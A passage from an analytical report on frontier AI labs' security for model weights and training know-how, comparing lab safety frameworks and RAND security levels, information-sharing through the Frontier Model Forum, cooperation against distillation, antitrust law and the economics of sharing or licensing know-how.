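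The level 5 standard that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose for buildings is the one American intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold some of their most closely guarded secrets. Such facilities need specialised construction and official accreditation, and may take years to complete. Labs also have to check that nobody has tampered with their hardware on its way from the factory, and at level 5 they use different suppliers for different compartments, so that one compromised supplier can't expose them all.

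Because of these delays, a lab that waits until its know-how justifies level 5 will be unprotected for years while it builds. RAND's researchers therefore suggest planning the slowest items early, even if the lab may never need them. Such a purchase is hard to justify for a company that considers only its own profits. As with the isolated facility in the earlier example, the company must spend most of the money before any secret is safer, and competitors may have caught up by the time the building opens.

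### What the labs promise to protect

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

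| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset covered | Model weights | Mainly model weights | "Critical assets", including weights, training data and customer data |
| Level of security | RAND level 2 with additions, level 3 or level 4, as recommendations | At least its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. Recommends roughly RAND level 4 for the whole industry | No RAND level, but a list of controls |
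| Trigger | Level 2 with additions for models that greatly help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Level 3 if a model greatly speeds up AI research, level 4 if it can automate a research team | ASL-3 for models that help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Level 4 for models that replace scarce weapons experts or automate research | Controls apply already. Extra safeguards before release at "High" capability, and during development at "Critical" |
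| Exceptions | Security that matches that of comparable models, or an open release whose benefits outweigh the risks | No promise to follow the industry recommendations alone | May relax safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar ones |
| Outside checks | Outside parties where Google considers it appropriate | Roughly yearly outside review of procedures, and outside review of some risk reports | Security audits and certification |

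Meta and xAI made vaguer promises in the frameworks they published in 2025. Meta said it would protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI said its security was good enough to stop a determined attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models.

#### Do the promises cover know-how?

Google's security commitments are explicitly about the theft of, or tampering with, model weights. OpenAI's list of critical assets begins with the word "including", so it may cover training methods, but the specific controls concern weights and access to unreleased models. Anthropic treats its training methods as confidential and removes them from its public reports, but its security targets concern the theft of models. xAI's "critical model information" could include some know-how, but the phrase contains no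 standard for protecting it.

The labs wrote these documents to deal with catastrophic harm, and a stolen model can do harm immediately. They also have less need to promise to protect know-how, because a leak would cost them money. So the lack of a promise is weak evidence about how much a lab spends on protecting it. But a lab's commercial motive doesn't account for the damage a leak might do to outsiders.

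In its framework, Google recommends security level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI development. It doesn't recommend a higher level because, it says, the acceleration will probably come from models combined with a company's working methods and tools, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. The framework sets no security level for those methods and tools, even though, if Google is right, they are a larger part of what a thief would want.

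Security for weights also protects know-how to some extent. The two RAND scales overlap almost completely at level 1, where the same logins, updates and encryption protect both weights and know-how. They diverge at higher levels, because a lab can guard its weights closely and still let every researcher read every training recipe.

### How Google's promise depends on other labs

Google writes in its framework that its measures would reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It repeats the point alongside the level 4 recommendation, which it says the whole field must adopt. The argument is that a thief could otherwise steal an equally dangerous model elsewhere instead of Google's.

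The argument is partly right. Suppose a thief tries to steal a dangerous model from each of two labs, with a 10% chance of success at the first and a 40% chance at the second. The thief has a 46% chance of getting at least one model. If the first lab halves its risk to 5%, the total falls to 43%. If the second lab's risk were also 10%, the same improvement would cut the total from 19% to 14.5%. The second lab's weakness therefore reduces the benefit of the first lab's improvement by about a third, from 4.5 percentage points to 3. Google's "only if" is literally true only when the thief is certain to succeed somewhere else.

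A later passage, which has more practical effect, sets out when Google may continue to develop or release a model that has crossed one of its thresholds. Google may do so if it reaches the recommended security level or judges its security adequate on other grounds. For example, its security may match or exceed that of other models with similar abilities or risks, or the benefits of releasing the weights openly may outweigh the dangers.

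Suppose Google builds a model that can automate the work of its research teams. Google recommends level 4 for such a model, but if two competitors with similar models are at level 2, this rule would let Google stay at level 2 and still meet its own framework. Google could choose a higher level, and it notes that its actual security may often exceed the recommended minimum. But the decision is Google's, and outsiders would find it hard to dispute. Google also follows the goals of RAND's levels without adopting RAND's lists of specific measures, so nobody can check its level against a list.

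Google has raised its standard since it began using such wording. Version 3.1 increased the recommended level for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. Google went no higher because it thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much. It accepts that states might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but expects defenders to adapt. For weapons, it argues that the groups that would gain most from a model that helps with them are unlikely to have the skill to steal it.

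### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptably low. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time.

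In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy, saying it wanted to keep what had worked and be more open about its decisions (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy separates what the company will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It lists security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own.

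Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do and all may end up worse off. If one careful developer stopped to improve its protections while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

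For its part, Anthropic promises to maintain or strengthen its existing ASL-3 protections. Once AI can automate AI research, it plans to pursue ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-equipped attackers. It also plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour. The logs could help catch an employee collecting know-how, but they would also put a great deal of sensitive material in one place and would need very good protection themselves. These plans commit Anthropic to effort and certain working practices rather than to a security level, which would specify the attackers its defences could stop.

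Under its level 4 recommendation, Anthropic would set the required security according to the strongest likely attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety system. Companies inside that system would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This makes sense for preventing catastrophe, but it offers much less to a lab worried about losing customers, because the competitors most able to use its training methods might well be members.

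#### Commitments that follow competitors upwards

Anthropic has also made three commitments that depend on its rivals:

- If it has a model that can automate AI research and clearly no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.
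- If one competitor adopts a much better protection at a cost Anthropic could also bear, it will make a serious effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

These commitments could raise standards, since one lab's improvement gives Anthropic a reason to follow, but they require evidence that is hard to get. The second requires strong evidence about the protections of every relevant competitor, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Labs keep the details of their security confidential, partly because the details would help attackers. As long as they do, a commitment to match good behaviour may never take effect, because nobody can confirm that other labs are behaving well.

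### Can matching hold everyone at a low level?

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomes the level 4 recommendation but objects that Anthropic's own plans fall short of it. thezvi argues that if the industry recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is not doing enough, and would expect Anthropic to try very hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do.

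Anthropic could accept the first half of this criticism. It has promised to say openly when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks from other companies' models. Its board and the trust that oversees it must also approve any decision that relies heavily on comparing its risks with those from other companies. The disagreement is about whether acting alone would help. Anthropic's argument is mainly about pausing, but a lab can improve its security without stopping work. The argument therefore applies fully only to security measures that slow research a great deal, and gives a lab little reason to put off measures that slow it only slightly.

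Peer-matching has a different problem, which arises even if every lab follows its rules honestly. Suppose two labs with similar models are both at security level 2, and each treats its security as sufficient if it matches the other's. Neither has to improve. The same rule would also keep both labs at level 4 if they were already there, so it tends to preserve whatever level they start from. For security to improve, one lab has to move first, and the earlier section on security spending explained why a lab might not.

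OpenAI's version of the clause avoids part of this problem. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk and says publicly what it is doing. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Two labs with this rule could not both relax their safeguards by citing each other, because each would have to be more protective than the other. But one lab with weak safeguards could still lead the others to relax theirs until they were only slightly more protective.

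According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, so the clause may change.

The case for matching competitors' security is much weaker for know-how than for weights, because a thief cannot steal a discovery from a lab that has not made it. If OpenAI had been the only lab that knew how to train reasoning models in early 2024, weak security at its competitors would not have exposed the method. Matching makes sense for know-how only when several labs already know the same secret.

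### What labs do in practice

The evidence about actual security consists of a few outside estimates and the companies' own statements, and the two kinds answer different questions.

#### Outside estimates

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it likely that many developers either already have the measures in levels 1 and 2 or ought to want them. They base this on how common and inexpensive the measures are, not on an inspection of any lab. They do not place any lab at level 3, the first level designed to stop dishonest employees and organised criminals.

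The leaks described earlier are consistent with this assessment but do not confirm it. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI is too old to show how the company protects its messages now, and a single mistake, such as Anthropic's exposure of the Claude Code source, can happen at a lab with generally good security.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written after the 2025 revision, ailabwatch asked for information that would help outsiders estimate OpenAI's security, including an open external audit, results from test attacks, and a clear account of which attackers OpenAI did and did not expect to stop. ailabwatch also noted that OpenAI had declined to share security incidents in the past.

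#### What the companies disclose

OpenAI has since disclosed more, saying in the governance framework that it encrypts its weights, requires more than one person to approve access to them, screens staff and watches for unusual activity. It also runs models in closed environments that block most outgoing connections by default. Outside auditors examine its controls under two widely used standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Such audits can show that a company has a sound security programme and follows it, but not whether a team of state-backed specialists could get in, the threat that RAND's higher levels address.

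In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would join its own teams in using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's defences. This is closer to the kind of test ailabwatch asked for. The announcement describes a plan, so it gives no results showing how well the defences held up.

The most specific evidence of internal access restrictions is a small change at Anthropic. The company used to share complete versions of its risk reports with all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised the complete version to at least 200 employees and given the rest a copy with a few passages removed. Anthropic says some information is sensitive enough to need more compartmentalisation, especially as the company grows.

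The change shows that Anthropic has tiers of clearance and limits some information to employees who need it, as a lab at RAND's level 2 or above would. It doesn't show how the company treats its training code or research discussions, which contain most of the know-how. The change also leaves fewer employees able to check whether the company has described its risks fairly. The same conflict between secrecy and scrutiny arose in the OpenAI dismissals.

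Know-how leaves a lab most easily through its employees, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that only a few employees could steal a model, and that people who wanted to misuse one would more likely trick the public version into helping them. That reasoning may be sound for weapons, but it does not apply to training methods, because outsiders usually cannot extract these from a chatbot, while hundreds of employees may know parts of them. A lab could meet such a standard and still have little protection against an employee who memorises a training recipe for a competitor.

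Google discloses less about its own practice. It mentions background checks, access restrictions and regular test attacks on its infrastructure, but its framework does not include the results. Google does not state which RAND level it has reached.

A lab could give outsiders better evidence of its security without revealing any real know-how. It could invent a plausible but worthless training recipe, store it in the same places as genuine ones, and hire skilled testers to try to obtain it by hacking, applying for jobs and chatting to researchers at conferences. It could then publish how many attempts succeeded, how long they took and how many it detected. If several labs did this each year, the results would also give Anthropic and Google some of the information about competitors that their conditional promises require.

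## What do rival labs share on purpose, and does it help?

Rival labs deliberately share threat information and know-how. Threat information covers attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use, and six large American companies have exchanged it under a formal agreement since 2025. Labs give away know-how in papers and open-weight models, and occasionally sell it. Threat information makes defence cheaper or more effective, but a lab that receives it would still lose just as much if its own know-how leaked. A licence can give a lab more reason to protect its know-how, while publication removes that reason.

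### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members. The Forum began with small trials. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies. In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share such information regularly, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

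A member that finds a problem first has to decide whether it belongs to one of three categories.

| Category | Examples | Use in protecting know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, tampered training data | Some, since attackers can use a manipulated model to extract secrets |
| Threats | Who is attacking, how, and the technical traces they leave | The most direct |
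| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own | Little |

If the information qualifies, the member can pass it on confidentially through the Frontier Model Forum's legal and technical system. Recipients may use it only for the nine purposes listed in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). All nine concern safety or security, and they include detecting threats, planning for incidents, testing models and repairing a company's own weaknesses. The rules are meant to protect members' intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

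Information shared for safety can overlap somewhat with proprietary know-how. One permitted use is training a model to close known safety gaps, including with artificially generated examples, and a good method for doing that could also improve the model in other ways. News of a dangerous capability can also reveal a lab's progress, as the Mythos announcement did, and rules about permitted uses can't make researchers forget what they have learned.

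By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have legitimate or harmful uses. In May it reported concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but gave no figures for attacks prevented or for each member's contribution. The Forum also represents the companies it was describing. Its reports are therefore weak evidence of how much safer sharing has made members, though they are good evidence that members do share information.

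The agreement also leaves out many possible targets. Neither SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any start-up belongs to the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

The largest gap for know-how is probably staff who change jobs. The six members hire researchers from one another, so none of them has much reason to help the others retain staff. They can have more reason to help each other against an outside attacker. In the earlier example of three competing labs, a leak from the originating lab to one rival cost the other rival 75. A lab can therefore gain by helping a competitor keep its secrets from a third company, even if it would like to learn those secrets itself.

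### Working together against distillation

The American labs have a common opponent of this kind in those who distill their models. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to share information about distillation that breached their terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The article cites unnamed people familiar with the matter and describes efforts to detect the copying.

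Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) lists information that would help, including account details, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text, so two labs can compare hashes to tell whether they have received the same prompt without sharing their customers' messages.

Pooling such evidence could help a lot. Suppose a reseller uses the same identities to open accounts at three labs, and each lab independently recognises 30% of them. If the labs combine their lists, they recognise 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Sharing evidence would also make it harder for a copier to move from a well-guarded lab to a less careful one, as Zhipu did when it gave up on Claude Fable.

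The same arithmetic shows why the labs might then put less effort into detection. A lab working alone that improves its detection rate from 30% to 40% catches another 10% of the accounts. If the three labs already pool their lists, the same improvement raises the combined rate only from about 66% to 71%. The lab that pays for the improvement gets about half the benefit it would have got alone, although the other two labs each benefit as much as it does.

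Cooperation has been more limited than the April report might suggest. Just Security quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, that members had "to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. Both accounts can be true, because labs can compare signs of copying without agreeing on a response.

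Congress may provide some help with common methods. An October bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct the American standards agency, NIST, to develop voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from legitimate sharing (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Without a common definition, labs may disagree about whether an account is suspicious or belongs to a good customer.

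### Do labs that share threat information spend less on security?

Two well-known economic models reach opposite conclusions about how sharing security information affects security spending. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that firms spend less when they share. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found that sharing and spending reinforce each other.

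#### When another firm's work replaces your own

In the 2003 model, some of each firm's security spending also protects the other firm, because the firms share what they learn. In the earlier example, a lab on its own does best to spend $61 million protecting a secret worth $1 billion. Suppose there are two such labs with different secrets, and each dollar one lab spends protects the second lab as much as 25 cents of the second lab's own spending.

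| Who shares | First lab's spending ($ millions) | Second lab's spending ($ millions) | First lab's spending plus expected loss | Second lab's spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 61 | 61 | 131 | 131 |
| Both | 49 | 49 | 119 | 119 |
| Only the second | 46 | 61 | 116 | 131 |

If both labs share, each saves $12 million and its chance of a leak stays at 7%. In the more general model of Gordon and colleagues, sharing always reduces spending, but security can rise or fall.

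The last row shows the temptation to free-ride. The first lab does better still if it accepts the other's information and withholds its own. The second lab then has to spend more, and the first benefits from that spending. If both labs reason this way, neither shares and both lose the $12 million. Gordon and colleagues concluded that sharing needs a further incentive to work, such as a reward for contributing.

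A small group that meets regularly can give its members some incentive to contribute, because they notice who never does and can stop helping them. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of cybersecurity companies, requires its members to contribute a minimum amount, while the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is voluntary.

#### When information makes spending more productive

Threat information can also make a lab's own spending more effective. For example, a description of an intruder's methods may allow a security team to search for the right traces instead of checking everything. In the Gordon-Loeb formula, this raises α, the productivity of spending. Doubling α has opposite effects on spending in these two cases:

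| Productivity of security spending | Best spending ($ millions) | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 | 61 → 45 | 7% → 5% |
| Doubles from 0.002 to 0.004 | 0 → 104 | 50% → 35% |

In the first case, defence was already cheap, so the lab mostly uses the improvement to save money. In the second, defence was too expensive to be worth buying until the lab got the new information. The dividing line in this example is 0.008. Labs are therefore most likely to spend more on security when they share information about attacks they could do little to stop before, such as well-hidden distillation campaigns. Information about ordinary break-ins probably saves them money instead.

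This also means a smaller security budget isn't necessarily a bad sign, since in the first case the lab spends a quarter less and is safer.

#### When customers reward security

Gal-Or and Ghose reached their result by adding customers and competition. In their model, two firms sell similar products and compete on price. Customers prefer the firm with better security, so investing in security brings in sales as well as preventing losses. Firms with more valuable sales have more reason to invest, and sharing strengthens that incentive. The gains from sharing are larger when the products are closer substitutes and when the firms are larger.

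| | Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn | Gal-Or and Ghose |
|---|---|---|
| What a firm gains from security | Lower losses from breaches | Lower losses and more demand from customers |
| Competition for customers | Left out | Firms compete on price |
| Effect of sharing on spending | Each firm spends less | Each firm has reason to spend more |

Frontier labs resemble the firms in Gal-Or and Ghose's model in that they are large and sell similar products, and that model fits the protection of customers' data. The model of Gordon and colleagues fits know-how better, because customers lose nothing when a training method leaks.

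### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves (*per se*). They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that misjudges whether an agreement is legal can be sued by the federal government, states and private parties.

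The antitrust risk depends on what the labs agree to do. Telling another lab that a network address belongs to an attacker hardly affects competition. Jointly refusing to serve a reseller looks more like a boycott. Agreeing to delay new models restricts what customers can buy, and a court might consider it illegal in itself.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The statement less clearly covers sharing evidence of distillation. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, points out that the statement makes an exception for information that reveals business details or affects prices. Evidence of distillation could do both, since it concerns what customers buy and how they use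 it. In late 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors.

Just Security argues that the resulting uncertainty deters useful cooperation, because company lawyers need time to examine each case while researchers need to act quickly. Official advice often takes months. Companies can reduce their legal risk by registering a formal joint research project, but an urgent exchange between two researchers rarely fits that procedure. The writers helped develop a bill on the subject, so they have a stake in the argument. They acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also be limiting cooperation.

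Labs have been cautious even when testing each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's systems but used only models they had already released to the public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis in Lawfare suggesting that antitrust concerns may keep unreleased models out of such work. Commercial secrecy would be enough to explain the same choice, since a lab has good reason not to let its main competitor study its next product.

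#### The proposed exemption

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July, alongside two members of the House. The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law if they served only to reduce certain serious AI risks:

- Companies could exchange information or assistance. A recipient would have to use it for security and have internal controls that limit other uses.
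- Companies could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI. They would first have to notify the Justice Department of the risk and the planned restriction.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove it had acted in good faith. The exemption would not cover price-fixing, boycotts, dividing up markets or exchanging price and cost information. The government could also ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the risks overall.

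The bill covers some theft of know-how. The risks it lists include theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by organisations they control, if this seriously threatens national security. It defines unauthorised access to include copying "nonpublic model information" as well as weights. But the bill normally wouldn't cover an American lab that learned a training method by hiring someone from another American lab, so it does little about one of the main ways know-how spreads.

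The provision on delays is more controversial because it could also increase profits. If several labs have similar models, a copier needs access to only one of them, so a single lab gains little by holding its own model back. A joint delay could keep copiers from accessing any of them. It would also give customers fewer new products and put less pressure on the labs to keep up with one another. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. By "moat-digging", the administration means that the companies want protection from competitors.

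Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether coordinated slowdowns needed special protection or whether genuine safety cooperation could already be identified under existing law. The case for an exemption is much stronger for sharing lists of attackers than for coordinated slowdowns, because competitors can exchange lists without reducing what they sell.

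### The 2015 Act and older sharing centres

The closest precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from antitrust and other liability when they share signs of a cyber threat with one another or with the federal government. The Act came 20 months after the 2014 statement, which could not bind the states or private parties.

The Act's long-term authority expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Industry groups want the protections to last until 2035, and a long-term renewal has support from both parties. But Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing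 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul wants the renewal to include limits on government pressure on social media companies.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much since the long-term law expired, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new participants. This is only a weak test of whether the Act matters, because short extensions have kept its protections in force most of the time. But it suggests that established groups keep sharing when they have working relationships and expect the law to survive.

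People disagree about whether the Act already covers distillation. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need but would like Congress to add distillation explicitly. Just Security argues that the Act deals with traditional cybersecurity and leaves out the newer risks. Either way, a lab's lawyer would have reason to be cautious, since a distillation campaign may consist entirely of prompts from paying customers.

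Older sharing centres show that legal protection alone doesn't produce useful information. In 1998 the federal government began encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). After the 2015 Act, it ran a system that automatically distributed technical signs of attacks. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of signs shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, after an important federal contributor stopped taking part. A network with hundreds of potential members may therefore depend on a few for most of its material.

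The Trump administration proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI in July 2025, but the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) reports that officials had no timetable for it in February 2026. An ISAC could include start-ups and other companies outside the Frontier Model Forum. But it would also have more members to monitor, and each would have more reason to doubt that sensitive information would stay inside the group.

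### Why a lab would give know-how away

Labs share know-how when they expect something in return, which might be better recruits, outside improvements to their models, sales of another product, or help from the people they shared it with.

#### Papers

Researchers value publication because it lets colleagues elsewhere see their work. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared biologists' job offers and found that the ones that allowed publishing tended to pay less. A lab that permits publication may therefore save money on salaries or attract people it couldn't otherwise hire.

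Whether better recruitment justifies publishing a secret depends on how much the secret is worth. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 60% chance that a technique will soon reach its competitors even if the lab doesn't publish it. If exclusive use would be worth $20 million, secrecy has an expected value of $8 million, and a modest improvement in recruitment could justify publishing. If exclusive use would be worth $1 billion, the expected value is $400 million, and almost no improvement in recruitment would be large enough.

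As commercial stakes have risen, labs have tightened their rules on publishing. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for publishing almost no technical details of GPT-4 in 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the frontier on general ability, so a competitor may have found the technique, or something better, by the time it can read the paper.

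Some followers still publish a great deal. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also published the main training method, although OpenAI had kept its own method secret. DeepSeek gained attention and the respect of potential recruits, and it had fewer paying customers to lose than OpenAI did.

#### Open-weight models

An open-weight release gives everyone a working model and reveals its network design, but not necessarily the training data, the failed experiments or the sequence of steps that produced the model. A lab can therefore give away a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars and keep much of the know-how behind it.

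In return, outside developers find faults, adapt the model to new uses and make it run on cheaper machines. The lab that released the model can use these improvements in its next one, but so can its competitors. Moonshot, for example, based the design of its Kimi K2 model closely on DeepSeek's V3.

Releasing models openly suits companies that make their money elsewhere. Meta earned most of its income from advertising, so giving away its Llama models cost it few sales. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Smaller developers could therefore improve Llama, while Meta could refuse it to the few companies with enough customers to compete with it. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly.

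#### Licences

A lab could also sell its know-how to a rival. As Arrow explained, this is difficult because the buyer has to hear the secret to judge its value. A close relationship can make it easier. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had rights to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. Those rights lasted until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, whichever came first. In 2024 Google licensed the technology of the start-up Character.AI and, in the same deal, hired its founders, who could explain the technology.

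In the earlier model of two competing labs, when the rival's cost was 40, the originating lab lost 400 from a leak and the rival gained 533. A licence with a one-off or yearly fee between those amounts would leave both better off than secrecy would. When the rival's cost was 60, the originating lab lost 889 and the rival gained only 711, so no fee could benefit both. Labs should therefore be more willing to license modest improvements than discoveries that put them far ahead.

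A possible sale also gives the originating lab more reason to protect the secret. Suppose the two labs in the first case would agree on a fee of 450. If the secret leaks before they sign, the originating lab loses 450, compared with 400 if it had never planned to sell. Once both labs have the secret, either can leak it. The seller can reduce this risk by requiring the buyer to maintain a certain level of security, and by collecting the fee in yearly payments that end if the secret becomes public through the seller's fault.

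### What steelmakers traded informally

Rivals can also exchange know-how without a contract. For *Cooperation between Rivals* (1987), Eric von Hippel interviewed managers and engineers at American steel minimills, which make steel mostly from scrap. All but one of the firms reported trading process know-how with others, including direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call an acquaintance at another mill. The acquaintance would usually help if the information wasn't vital to their own firm, and would expect a similar favour later. Some mills even trained competitors' workers for free.

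Such trading can benefit the firms as well as their engineers. Suppose two mills each know one trick. Using a trick saves a mill $100,000 a year, and being the only one to use it is worth another $30,000.

| | Value to the first mill | Value to the second mill |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tells the other | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| Both tell | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Only the second tells | $230,000 | $100,000 |

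A mill that takes know-how without sharing any gains an extra $30,000 once. If the other mill then stops helping, the first loses $70,000 on every later exchange of the same kind. Trading can therefore last if the engineers expect to keep dealing with one another and using a trick is worth more than being the only one to have it.

AI researchers have similar networks of friends and former colleagues, and much of what they know probably meets this condition. A way to diagnose a failing training run may save any lab a week without giving its owner a noticeable lead. The condition fails for major discoveries. Suppose using a new method is worth $100 million, and being the only lab to use it is worth another $150 million. If two labs have one such method each, each lab gets $250 million by keeping its method secret but only $200 million by trading.

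Two features of AI make informal trading of know-how riskier than it was in the steel industry. Someone can explain a very valuable idea in a few sentences, so a harmless favour and a major leak may look alike. Researchers also have a personal interest in helping people who might later offer them a job, and they may judge the value of a secret differently from their employer. But a total ban would stop the lab's researchers from getting answers from outside. A lab could instead ban a short list of topics and let staff keep trading know-how on the rest.

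### Which arrangements change the incentive to protect know-how?

Most current sharing affects how well a lab's security works, rather than how much the lab would lose from a leak.

| Arrangement | What the lab would lose from a leak | Protecting the know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of threat information | Unchanged | Cheaper or more effective |
| Pooled detection of distillation | Unchanged | More effective, but each lab has less reason to pay for its own detection |
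| Publication | Nothing, once the know-how is public | Unnecessary |
| Open-weight release | Less for what the model reveals, unchanged for the rest | Still needed for training methods |
| Licence to a rival | More, if a leak would end the fees | Harder, because another company has the secret |
| Informal trading | Less for the know-how traded | Harder, because more people know it |
| Binding security standard | More, if a breach of the rules brings a penalty | Less of a competitive disadvantage, because rivals bear the cost too |

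Of these, only a binding standard directly addresses a lab's fear of falling behind if it tightens security alone. In the earlier example, a measure worth $50 million to a lab cost it $80 million if it acted alone and $20 million if every competitor did the same.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that might eventually set such rules. The Information reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modeled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers.

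FINRA can fine its members and expel them from the industry, because most brokers must belong to it by law. A voluntary AI body could not stop an expelled lab from training models, but it could cut a careless lab off from shared threat information, which would give that lab a reason to improve if the information were valuable enough. The founders would also need to decide whether the standard should cover training methods, which most of the labs' own commitments leave out.

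## What can law and public money do?

Trade secret law lets a lab sue a rival that steals its know-how, but it does little about researchers who simply remember what they learned. Recent laws on frontier AI deal mainly with model weights. Governments could use liability, subsidies or minimum standards to push labs to spend more on security. In a simple example, each can raise spending to the level that is best for society. In practice, all three depend on facts that are hard to observe, such as whether a theft took place or what a lab's security budget bought.

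### What trade secret law protects

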